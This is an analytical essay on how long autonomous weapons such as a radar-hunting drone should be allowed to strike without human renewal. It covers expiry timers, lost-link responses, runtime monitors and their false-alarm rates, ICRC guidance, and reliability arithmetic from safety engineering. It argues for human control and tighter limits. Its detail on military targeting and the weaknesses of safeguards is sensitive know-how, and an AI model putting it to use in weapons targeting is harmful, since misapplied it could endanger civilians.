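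The Marine Corps Association offers a sample statement of intent whose desired result is to destroy enemy radar equipment "in order to prevent early detection of subsequent coalition air attacks". A lieutenant who knew that purpose would see that capturing the equipment works as well as destroying it. But if someone translating this intent into constraints encoded only the instruction to destroy the equipment, the drone would bomb radars that had already been captured.

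The commander could add more rules, but each would cover only a case that somebody had thought of. A rule against firing within a kilometre of a friendly radio beacon would have saved this patrol, if the patrol had carried a working beacon and jamming had not drowned it out. The same rule would not save an enemy crew that had surrendered and was waiting beside its truck.

A drone might instead carry a language model that checks each strike against the statement of intent. The model might detect friendly uniforms around the truck before the engineers climbed in. It might also get an ordinary case wrong, and nobody could verify it as they could a clock. It would be safest to let the model veto strikes but never approve one that the simple checks had refused. Even then, the model would have no information that headquarters had called off the air raid.

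### Bounding the delegation

Constraints may not need to reproduce intent. The commander could keep the intent and give the drone only a small, closely limited part of the job. The constraints would then have to keep the damage tolerable if that part was mistaken. Hepworth and colleagues come close to this view when they describe intent as bounds on a machine's actions. The advice to prove only envelope-level properties is also close to it.

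The argument is strongest for limits on time, area and the number of strikes. Unlike a rule about beacons, which protects only against the danger it describes, an expiry time also reduces the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, because they have less time to occur. At the constant rate of 0.01 per hour from the earlier examples, cutting the mission from ten hours to two lowers the chance of such an event from 9.5% to 2%. These limits also leave the commander fewer outcomes to assess before launch, which is why the ICRC asks for them.

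One weakness of the reply is that limiting the damage does not make it lawful or acceptable. The patrol died within every limit the commander had set, and on the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander should have assessed each possible strike as well as the total. The other weakness is that tight limits prevent good decisions. If a radar 300 metres outside the square starts tracking the aircraft at 05:00, the drone must leave it alone, even though a lieutenant would attack it. NATO wants subordinates to know the purpose partly so that they can use such openings, which a machine given only limits will miss.

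The importance of these weaknesses depends on what else is in the square. Over open sea or empty desert, almost nothing but the enemy's radars could match the profile, and a commander could accept even the worst use of four missiles. If friendly troops might enter the square before morning, the worst outcome is that the missiles kill the patrol. The commander could then end the drone's authority before the earliest hour the troops might arrive, or shrink the square to the part they could not reach.

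## What should the system do when time runs out, contact is lost or an assumption fails?

The radar drone loses its authority to strike at 06:00, but it is still in the air and may still carry four missiles. Someone has to decide before launch where it will go after that, and what it will do if a radio link fails or a lens ices over at 01:00.

### Knowing when to stop

An expiry time needs only a clock, but clocks can fail, so a careful designer adds a second one and ends the mission when either reaches the limit. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independently, both fail in one mission in a million. Two clocks with the same software are not independent because they can share an error, as happened with the Patriot's rounding error. A battery that runs flat, like the back-up in scattered mines, is a better second timer than another software clock.

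A lost link is a little harder to recognise, because silence may be due to jamming, a hill in the way, a broken radio or an operator who has sent nothing. Ground stations therefore usually send a signal at regular intervals. Suppose a station sends one a minute and 5% are lost at random. A drone that reacted to every missing signal would react about 30 times in a ten-hour mission. If it waited for three misses in a row, it would react wrongly on about 7% of such missions, but would take about three minutes to notice a real loss.

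Most radio-controlled drones have a lost-link procedure that makes the aircraft circle, fly home or land after a set time without contact. The procedure is software and can fail. In 2010 a U.S. Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from flying home as programmed, and it strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

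Spacecraft engineers allow much longer silences. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how probes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory handle them. Each command from Earth resets a countdown, usually to several days. If the countdown reaches zero, the probe acts as if it can no longer receive commands. The Saturn probe Cassini would then enter safe mode, switching off everything inessential and turning its main antenna towards the Sun. If no command arrived within 15 hours, it began swapping radio parts, with pauses of five to seven hours. It repeated the cycle until a command arrived.

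A space probe in safe mode endangers nobody, so its engineers can wait for days. A weapon may kill someone within a minute of losing contact, which is a reason to end its authority to strike much sooner. But if losing contact ends that authority, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming the link. The Ukrainian modules that continue an attack under jamming are designed to prevent this. It matters what the weapon is doing when the link fails. Finishing an attack on a vehicle that a person chose ten seconds ago is much easier to justify than starting a search for new targets.

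None of this helps the radar drone, because it has no reliable link and its designers expect silence. It also doesn't help when an assumption fails without any detectable sign, as when the patrol captured the radar truck.

### Five ways to end a mission

Each response to a trigger creates a hazard of its own.

| Response | What it needs | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Fuel and good navigation | An armed aircraft flies over friendly troops, who may shoot at it, or leads the enemy to its base |
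| Keep watching without authority to strike | Fuel and a reliable weapons lock | The radars stay in action, and the enemy may shoot the drone down |
| Ask for renewal | A link and a person free to answer | The transmission reveals the drone's position, and the answer may come late or without thought |
| Self-neutralise | A mechanism that makes the weapon unable to function | The drone comes down with explosive still on board, and anyone may find it |
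| Self-destruct | A reliable charge and a safe place | The blast or debris may hurt people below, and the aircraft is lost |

The response must not rely on whatever has failed. A drone that has lost its position fix may fly "home" to the wrong place, and one meant to destroy itself in open country needs a way to locate it. Withdrawing the authority to strike works almost anywhere and is easy to reverse. For the radar hunt, this would be a sensible first step, whichever trigger occurs, before choosing what to do with the aircraft.

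Holding fire isn't always safe either. If a ship's automatic gun locked itself during a missile attack, the crew could die. Morgan reports that spacecraft designers accept a similar exception for critical events that allow no second attempt, when the software puts completing the event ahead of the craft's safety. Even an orderly stop at a bad moment can mean losing planned observations. In April 2025 the Juno probe went into safe mode twice while flying past Jupiter, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby (SatNews, 2025).

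### How a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions

To react to a failed assumption, the drone needs a runtime monitor, software that checks during the mission whether a constraint or an assumption still holds. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they check, and built one of each kind for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

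- A monitor of operating conditions compares measurements with written limits. Theirs checked the aircraft's position and angles against a permitted approach path.
- A monitor of unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training images. Theirs measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is), and rejected images with extreme values.
- A monitor of the model itself looks for signs of error in its internal values or its answers. Theirs recorded the values that accompanied correct detections and flagged anything outside that range.

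The written limits also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor couldn't check this because the image data included no weather records. Similarly, the radar drone can't check whether a ceasefire has begun.

How unfamiliar an input is gives only a rough guide to whether the model will get it wrong, too. Dario and colleagues explain that a model may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

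Some changes show up only across many images. When civilian trucks replaced radar vehicles in an earlier example, wrong matches increased even though no single truck looked odd. A count of passing trucks might have revealed the change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitors to detect shifts in the data as a whole as well as single strange inputs.

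Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. If each of four image properties had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm on a normal image, 3.9% of normal images would set one off. At one image a second, that is about 140 false alarms an hour. Spacecraft software often waits until a fault has appeared several times in a row before responding. If successive images were independent, requiring five alarms in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm in ten hours to 0.3%. The real figure would be higher, because one odd cloud can stay in view for minutes and affect many images in a row.

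### What happens outside the laboratory

Monitors have had mixed results in real or altered conditions. *RAPT* (2026) tested one on a real humanoid robot. It caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a ten-minute run that was deliberately difficult. That is a good result for a robot trial, but with only 15 normal runs, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and 32% per run. If all 15 had lasted ten minutes, one false alarm would mean a rate of 0.4 an hour, enough to abort 98% of ten-hour missions.

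A monitor can catch nearly every failure by objecting to nearly everything. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared five failure detectors after a change to the robot's camera:

| Detector | Failed runs it caught | Good runs it let pass |
|---|---|---|
| RND-OE | 100% | 22% |
| logpZO | 99% | 32% |
| VFD, the paper's own method | 90% | 54% |
| ACE | 73% | 74% |
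| STAC | 72% | 63% |

None of the five would be much use to a commander. The most sensitive would stop almost four out of five good runs, and ACE would miss more than a quarter of the failures.

Headline scores can hide this problem. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025), a simple baseline detector had an AUROC of 95%, which means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar case, it would rate the unfamiliar one as stranger 95% of the time. But a working monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the baseline's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64%. For example, a detector would get that score if it caught 64% of unfamiliar cases and 64% of its alarms were right.

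The detector that does best on a benchmark may not be the best one in deployment. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector of unfamiliar images changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings, and in most of those the scores were not close. This is partly due to flaws in the benchmarks. By one measure of similarity, at least 93.7% of a standard benchmark's "unfamiliar" images passed a threshold that 95% of the familiar ones pass.

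### The price of an alarm

Suppose a monitor on the ten-hour mission raises false alarms at 0.02 per hour, and every alarm aborts the mission. False alarms alone would then abort 18% of missions. If failures arise at 0.01 per hour, as in the earlier examples, and the monitor catches 80% of them, undetected failures arise at 0.002 per hour. The risk of an undetected failure during the mission then falls from 9.5% to 2.0%. Real alarms come at 0.008 per hour and false ones at 0.02, so only 29% of alarms are real, and a crew may start to ignore them.

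How much false alarms disrupt a mission depends heavily on how the system responds to them. If they came once an hour, aborting at each one would cut short nearly every ten-hour mission. Locking the weapons for ten minutes each time would take up about 14% of the search time. A commander can therefore use a far more sensitive monitor if an alarm only suspends the authority to strike, although the lock must stay on for as long as the condition that triggered it lasts.

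The 80% figure also needs care because it is an average over failures that somebody thought to test. If four in five failures are of foreseen kinds, and the monitor catches 95% of those but only 20% of the rest, it still catches 80% overall. But the unforeseen kinds, a fifth of all failures, then make up four-fifths of the undetected ones. If an inventive enemy raises their share of all failures to two-fifths, the undetected risk rises from 2.0% to 3.4% with no change in the monitor.

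We should expect this pattern because engineers write rules for dangers they can name, and set the sensitivity of learned monitors with examples they have collected. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that in medical imaging it is often impractical to collect every kind of fault found in real images. Nobody can collect examples of tricks that an enemy has not yet invented. Morgan writes that spacecraft designers usually don't require protection against design errors or sabotage, and assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but the accidents Perrow studied came from several faults at once.

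Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs can catch unforeseen events better than rules can, because they require examples only of normal conditions. They might detect smoke or a new kind of camouflage that no engineer had listed, but they can detect an event only if it changes something they measure.

### San Francisco in the dark

Designers of driverless cars have relied on stopping and asking for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

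Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that traffic lights began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops were unrelated to the dark traffic lights, and over 96% of them ended when the car drove on by itself.

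The city's account is harsher. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended the service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city admits that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut, and believes its records miss many incidents.

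The numbers in the two accounts mostly match. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand, which fits the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

Waiting was the cautious choice for a single car at a dark intersection, but the stopped car was a danger to the ambulance behind it. Stopping is safe only where the machine won't be in the way, so a designer who calls it the "safe state" is assuming that nobody else on the road needs that space.

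Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights might go dark, but it had assumed that its staff could answer cars' requests for confirmation quickly. That assumption failed when one power cut made hundreds of cars need staff at the same time. Waymo had written its rules for these requests during early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not adjusted them to the size of its fleet. No single car's sensors could have detected the surge in requests. Waymo has since added an alert for such surges and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

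The same event can also cut machines off from help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Stopped machines can also trap one another, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed with robotaxis. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

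A fleet of drones could overwhelm its reviewers in the same way. Suppose fifty drones normally send about five renewal requests an hour between them. Two officers, each taking six minutes per request, can handle twenty an hour. If a storm sets off all fifty monitors at once, the last drone waits two and a half hours for a decision. The officers could clear the queue in under 13 minutes by spending 30 seconds on each request, but they would barely read what they were approving.

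### What a renewal must contain

In the ICRC's view, these measures are still necessary even though the drone switches itself off at 06:00, because a self-deactivation mechanism does not "in and of itself" fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The timer limits how long the drone can do harm, but it does not verify anything about a strike at 05:59. Where nobody can intervene and the weapon has to disable itself, the ICRC also wants a back-up that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. As with scattered mines, a timer can only be set to an estimate of when that will be.

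The ICRC also says that the information behind an attack must be up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It doesn't set out a procedure for renewals, but the standard for one follows fairly directly. A renewal lets the drone strike without further human action, just as activation did, so the officer who grants it should have to make the same assessment again. For the radar hunt, this means fresh answers about:

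- the surroundings, including any civilians or friendly troops who have entered the square since 20:00
- the targets, including whether the enemy still holds and uses the radars
- the machine, including its last reliable position fix, its alarms and its remaining missiles
- the purpose, including whether the aircraft are still coming and whether a ceasefire has begun.

The drone can supply only the answers about itself and some of those about the square. If the officer's screen shows only the drone's data, the officer will probably repeat the drone's mistakes. The patrol that captured the radar truck would have appeared as a valid target, and only a report from the patrol's headquarters could have corrected that.

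The officer also needs enough time and the authority to refuse, and should be able to grant less than the drone requests, such as two more hours in half the square. An unbroken record of approvals doesn't show whether officers are checking the requests. Commanders could test this by planting errors in practice requests. If the officers caught all 30 planted errors, commanders could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate was below about 10%.

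Even a drone that receives no signal over the square could get a renewal by flying out of the jammed area. At 50 metres per second, it would reach a point 30 km away in ten minutes, so the round trip would take 20 minutes of the ten hours. The drone should lock its weapons before it leaves and unlock them only if an officer approves the renewal. If it could still attack while waiting for an answer, a busy headquarters or a jammed radio would extend the mission without anyone having decided to.

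## Are fixed limits worth their cost, and how long should they be?

A drone that leaves the square to ask for a renewal stops hunting for about 20 minutes. One renewal takes up little of a ten-hour mission, but hourly renewals would take up 30% of it. Ending the mission after five hours would lose even more time. If each radar transmits at random, once every eight hours on average, the shorter mission would cut the drone's chance of catching a particular radar on the air from 71% to 46%. Limits on duration are worth these losses only if they prevent something worse. There are four arguments that they do, and each depends on conditions that aren't always met.

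### What the case for limits assumes

The simplest argument for a fixed limit is that it caps the chance of failure. For a single mission this is always true, because cumulative risk never falls. For a whole campaign it is true only if nobody flies the missing hours on another night, or if a check between flights repairs something. Small risks also add up over many missions. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking friendly forces at each encounter. The Patriot had millions of potential encounters with friendly forces, so at that rate a major war would bring hundreds of such strikes.

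A time limit also caps the damage that a broken weapon can do before anyone corrects it. This matters most if the failure stays hidden until the mission ends and the weapon can keep doing harm after its first mistake. Both are true of a drone with four missiles over a quiet road. Over a busy road, the drone might fire all four within minutes of failing, in which case loading fewer missiles would help more than shortening the mission.

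Another argument for limits is that they bring people back to the decision with fresh information. Scharre illustrates the value of this with a case from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft attacked a Serbian radar with a bomb that a crew member steered by remote control. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later clearly showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

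The case is a stronger argument for human judgement than for time limits. A renewal two hours earlier would not have saved the church, because only someone watching that particular strike could see the steeple. Renewals update what the commander knows about the area, the targets in general and the purpose of the mission. They help only if the commander has news from a source other than the drone.

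Finally, a limit is easier to check than a machine's judgement. Testers can run a clock past its expiry time and see whether the weapons lock, but they can't test the recognition software on every truck it might encounter. However, complicated software can mishandle dates and times. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they first crossed the international date line. This advantage therefore depends on having a clock and a weapons lock that work independently of everything else on board.

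### Flying where nobody can call

The most serious objection to short limits is that militaries often build autonomous weapons so that they can fly for long periods without a radio link. Hall (2017), a retired Air Force colonel who analysed autonomy for the U.S. Joint Staff, makes this case in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. Hall expected fast fighting under poor communications to increase the need for autonomy. A short limit might remove the weapon's advantage in the conditions where an army needs it.

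The time limit starts at activation, so the hours spent flying to the target area don't count. Scharre also points out that jamming seldom cuts off all communication. Advanced militaries can use short-range, low-bandwidth radios that resist jamming. A drone could send a picture of a radar and its surroundings to a person in a nearby aircraft, who would approve or refuse the strike. Scharre therefore doubts that militaries often need offensive weapons that strike without human approval.

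That reply works where a crewed aircraft can stay close enough, but less well under water, where communication is difficult, and deep inside enemy territory, where a crew would be in danger. In those places a time limit does mean missing targets. These losses are easier to avoid at sea than over land, because a commander can justify longer missions where there are few civilians.

Hall adds that potential adversaries might not accept the same limits. But an army has reason to adopt limits for its own protection whatever the enemy does, because a shared fault could turn its whole fleet on friendly forces at once. Hall's point is stronger against limits that protect only civilians on the other side. Those may put the army at a military disadvantage, and the case for them has to rest on law and ethics.

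An enemy can also wait out a timer. If radar crews know that every drone must stop after five hours, they can stay silent for five hours and then switch on. This would hardly matter in the radar hunt, because the mission is to protect the aircraft and a silent radar can't track them. It would matter in a campaign to destroy the radars or to keep a road closed for days. The commander could respond by varying the expiry times and sometimes sending a second drone as the first one leaves. This would work even if a treaty published the maximum time limit, because the crews still wouldn't know when a particular drone had arrived or whether another was on its way, but it would require more drones.

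### A clock or a condition?

The objection that no single number of hours could suit every mission is correct. A five-hour limit can be cautious over open sea but reckless over a town, and even supporters of strict control such as Article 36 accept this premise.

One alternative is to limit missions by condition, so that the drone stops when it loses its position fix or sees civilians nearby. Supporters of time limits don't reject this. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, summarises a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI. The report calls for a combination of controls on the weapon itself, such as time and area limits, controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and human supervision.

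A condition can end a mission only if something on board detects it. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 80% of failures, but undetected failures still arose at 0.002 per hour. With a 5% ceiling on cumulative risk, the monitor would extend the permitted mission from about 5 hours to about 26. It would not justify an unlimited mission, and it still could not detect a ceasefire. It is therefore best to combine a time limit set for the particular place with conditions that can end the mission sooner.

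Industrial safety rules already require operators to justify how often they test equipment, without prescribing the interval. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in chemical plants and similar industries. The standard requires operators to calculate how likely a shut-off valve is to fail when needed and to derive the test interval from that, rather than follow a fixed schedule such as every six months. A rule for autonomous weapons could likewise require every commander to set an expiry time and record the evidence for it.

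### More launches and more signatures

Shorter flights mean more launches, and some faults appear at launch. If a drone has a 2% chance of a start-up fault on each flight and a hazard rate of 0.005 per hour after that, one ten-hour flight has a 6.8% risk of failure. Splitting it into five two-hour flights raises the combined risk to 14%. The effect was stronger in the engineers' model of the submarine Autosub3.

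Renewing the drone's authority in the air avoids most of this problem, because nobody restarts the machine. A crew can also wait for start-up faults to appear where they do no harm, as the Autosub3 team did by watching the submarine in open water first. The drone could spend its first hour over friendly territory with its weapons locked, reporting what it would have struck. The objection then applies only to weapons that must land or restart to get a renewal.

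A different danger of renewals is that officers stop thinking about them. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in automation for the Patriot's attacks on friendly forces in the 2003 Iraq war, and warns that such trust leaves a person in the loop in name only. He prefers the arrangement in C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM automatically marks sectors around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, but an operator still has to confirm that each target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing the button.

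The C-RAM operator has specific questions to answer, which probably makes it harder to approve by habit. An officer who renews a ten-hour search has vaguer questions and may see nothing alarming for weeks. Training and planted errors can help, but relying on them alone would be unwise. To answer this objection, a commander also needs a limit that works even if the officers approve everything, such as a rule that the drone must land for a full inspection after two renewals.

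### Limits that outsiders can't see

Governments that distrust each other can't easily check a time limit in software. The ICRC notes that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. An inspector can open such a weapon and count the submunitions, but finding a five-hour expiry time in a drone's software would prove little, because the army could change it to fifty hours the next day.

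Physical limits are easier to verify. A weapon whose battery lasts two hours can't search for ten, and an army can't fit a bigger battery without leaving signs of the change. But long-range aircraft need fuel for the journey, so their endurance is a poor guide to how long they are allowed to strike. After an incident, flight records could show what happened, if the owner handed them over unaltered. The objection about verification therefore largely holds for treaties. It doesn't weaken the case for limits within an army, where the commander's own testers can inspect the clock and the weapons lock.

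Opponents of a treaty, including Russia, argue that existing law is enough. Hall thought it premature to discuss future changes to law or policy, but the national safeguards he described give that argument some support. American weapons go through legal and safety reviews before full development, and in 2017 he judged that the policy on autonomy "remains relevant and authoritative". The U.S. Navy's submarine record suggests that internal procedures can work well. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing, and in 2003 an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

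Scharre doubts that many countries could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. A review before production also can't establish who will be in the square on a particular night. The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but insufficient, partly because governments disagree about which limits the existing rules imply. Hall himself warned that policy without regular review could leave inadequate safeguards in place.

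Existing law and policy already give commanders reason to justify the length of a mission, and a conscientious commander could set a good limit without a treaty. But existing law and policy can't ensure that two allies would set the same limit given the same facts. The ICRC's reply is therefore persuasive if the aim is a common standard, but less important to a commander already willing to do the calculation.

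### How safety engineers choose an interval

Engineers face a similar problem with safety devices that stand idle for most of their lives. If a shut-off valve sticks open, nobody may notice until someone tests it or an emergency requires it to close. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a formula for the average chance that such a device is in an undetected failed state:

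λT/2

The average fraction of time a drone spends in an unnoticed failed state is about λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between full tests. This is the earlier estimate of the hours spent in that state, λT²/2, divided by T. With λ = 0.01 per hour, a drone that nobody checks for ten hours spends about 5% of that time in an unnoticed failed state on average. A full check every four hours would reduce that to 2%.

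*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows how much a test helps when it can find only some of the possible faults. An imaginary valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years, so its average chance of being in a failed state is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, lowers that chance to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because most of the remaining chance comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

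The same arithmetic shows why very frequent renewals aren't worth the effort. Suppose failures that the officer renewing the mission can see occur at a rate of 0.006 per hour, and failures that show up only in an inspection after landing occur at 0.004 per hour. The table gives the average share of a ten-hour flight that the drone would spend in an unnoticed failed state.

| Renewals | Share of time in a failed state |
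|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Every two hours | 2.6% |
| Every half hour | 2.2% |

Introducing a two-hour limit almost halves the exposure. Shortening that limit to half an hour barely changes the exposure, but the officer then has four times as many forms to sign and more reason to stop reading them.

The formula doesn't fit every mission. According to HSE, it suits devices that are needed in an emergency no more than once a year, and as a rule of thumb the rate of such emergencies multiplied by T should be far below 1. For the drone, an emergency arises whenever something appears that it must not strike. At sea that might happen once in 100 hours, so a five-hour interval gives 0.05. In a town it might happen once a minute, which gives 300, and a broken drone would make its first mistake long before the next check. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* also cautions that this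 way of measuring failure is mainly meant for hardware, whereas many of the drone's likely errors are in software.

In 1995, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories maintained programs that ran for long periods, including one that collected telephone billing data. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed deliberately stopping such programs when they were least busy and restarting them in a clean state, which they called rejuvenation. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1997), in *On the analysis of software rejuvenation policies*, explain that a planned stop takes the program out of service but is less disruptive than an unplanned failure.

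Restarting after a set interval can be the cheapest policy only if the hazard rate rises with time. If the rate is constant or falling, the cheapest policy is always to restart either at once or never. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi proved this in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, which extended the 1995 model. They cite the Patriot as perhaps the most vivid example of software that ages in a safety-critical system.

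In a simplified model of the drone, the hazard rate rises steadily from zero to 0.02 per hour over ten hours, which gives the same ten-hour risk as before, 9.5%. An early return counts as a loss of one unit and a failure as a loss of fifty. The average loss is lowest, at 0.44 units per hour of flight, when the drone returns about every four and a half hours. It is 0.60 with a return every two hours and 0.59 with a return every ten, so a two-hour limit is about as wasteful as a ten-hour one.

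This calculation assumes that a failure announces itself, as it does when a billing program crashes. A drone with a corrupted target profile gives no sign, so checks are useful even at a constant rate, because they end failures that have already begun. If each check costs c and each hour in an unnoticed failed state costs h, the cost per hour is roughly c/T + hλT/2. It is lowest when

T = √(2c/(hλ))

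With c = 1, h = 5 and λ = 0.01, the best interval is 6.3 hours. Making the weapon four times as reliable only doubles the interval.

Both calculations weigh a wrong strike against other losses, which is reasonable for errors in a billing system but not for a strike on a family in a truck. The law of war doesn't let a commander accept an unlawful strike to save fuel. The theory is better used to show when an interval is too short to be worthwhile, while the maximum depends on the risks the commander is prepared to accept.

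### Setting a limit for the radar hunt

Suppose the commander will accept at most a 5% chance that the machine fails during a mission. If the failure rate λ is constant, the longest permitted mission is −ln(0.95)/λ. With λ = 0.01 per hour, that is 5.1 hours, about half the planned night.

By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a λ of at most 0.01 per hour. A commander with a 5% risk ceiling can therefore plan a mission about one-sixtieth as long as the failure-free record. With a 1% ceiling, the fraction falls to one three-hundredth, so a ten-hour mission requires about 3,000 failure-free hours. Those hours must come from representative conditions, including flights as long as the planned mission.

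The age of the commander's information also limits how long the mission should last. In the earlier model, civilians entered the square 0.04 times per hour. If one group in ten stops close enough to a radar for a strike to harm them, the assumption about civilians fails at a rate of 0.004 per hour. A ceasefire, expected after thirty days on average, adds 0.0014 per hour. At the combined rate, the information has a 5% chance of being wrong after 9.5 hours. If the reconnaissance ended an hour before activation, that leaves 8.5 hours for the mission.

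To cap the damage, the commander can assume that the drone's recognition software is broken from the start and estimate how often the drone would find a wrong target to strike. If it would find one every six hours in the square, a six-hour limit means a drone with broken software makes one wrong strike on average. A commander who can't accept even one wrong strike should send the drone without missiles.

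The lowest of the three ceilings applies. The table repeats the calculation for a patch of open sea and for one square kilometre of a town. At sea, the civilian risk is a hundred times lower, and a broken drone would find a wrong target once every 100 hours. In the town, ten groups of civilians arrive every hour, one in ten stops near a radar, as before, and a broken drone would find a wrong target every minute.

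| Ceiling | Radar square | Open sea | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, with 300 failure-free hours | 5.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Machine, with 3,000 failure-free hours | 51 hours | 51 hours | 51 hours |
| Age of the information | 8.5 hours | 35 hours | 0 |
| Tolerable damage | 6 hours | 100 hours | 1 minute |
| Lowest, with 300 failure-free hours | 5.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 0 |
| Lowest, with 3,000 failure-free hours | 6 hours | 35 hours | 0 |

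Ten times as much testing allows the mission at sea to last 35 hours instead of 5.1, but it adds less than an hour in the square and nothing in the town. The commander's information about the town would be out of date after three minutes, and it was already an hour old. No expiry time makes the search acceptable there, so a person would have to look at each target just before the strike.

Even the lowest ceiling is too long, because the risks add up. After 5.1 hours in the square, the chance that either the machine or the information has failed is about 8%. To keep the combined risk below 5%, the commander must stop after three hours. Over the planned ten hours, it would be 15%.

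Three hours may be enough if they are timed to the aircraft's crossing, the only period when the radars must be silent. For a 05:30 crossing, the commander could activate the drone at 02:30, with fresh reconnaissance, instead of at 20:00. If the drone is needed all night, the commander can authorize it for three hours at a time. Renewals would update the information and end some hidden failures, but the chance of at least one machine failure over ten hours would still be 9.5% unless the renewals included repairs. The commander therefore needs a limit for the whole night as well as one for each renewal, because otherwise the rule would allow an endless series of short missions.

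### When nobody knows the failure rate

This method's weakness is that commanders in a war rarely know λ. The enemy changes tactics, and engineers change the software. Hall acknowledges that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how such systems will perform against an adversary that adapts.

Expert opinion can also be very uncertain. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests to Scharre that the engineers were closer. If experts disagreed as much about the drone, with rates from 0.01 to 0.00001 per hour, a 5% ceiling would allow missions of anywhere from 5.1 hours to seven months. The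 commander should use the 0.01 rate, particularly if it comes from the people who maintain the machine.

Combat experience can replace some of the missing tests. Sixty failure-free hours would justify a limit of about one hour at a 5% risk ceiling, and the limit could grow as the record does. The count should start again after a software update or a change in the enemy's methods. The record is useful only if someone examines what the drone struck, because a mission without reported errors may not have been investigated.

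A commander can set several useful limits without knowing λ. The commander knows when the reconnaissance ended, when a friendly patrol might enter the square and when farmers start driving to market, and also chooses the number of missiles and the size of the area. Ending the mission before the patrol can arrive, halving the square and loading two missiles instead of four would all reduce the possible harm, whatever the true failure rate is.

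If even the pessimistic estimate is a guess and the surroundings are changing by the hour, no calculation can justify letting the drone choose its targets. The commander can still send it with its missiles disabled to record where the radars are, and leave the strikes to someone who can look at each radar first.
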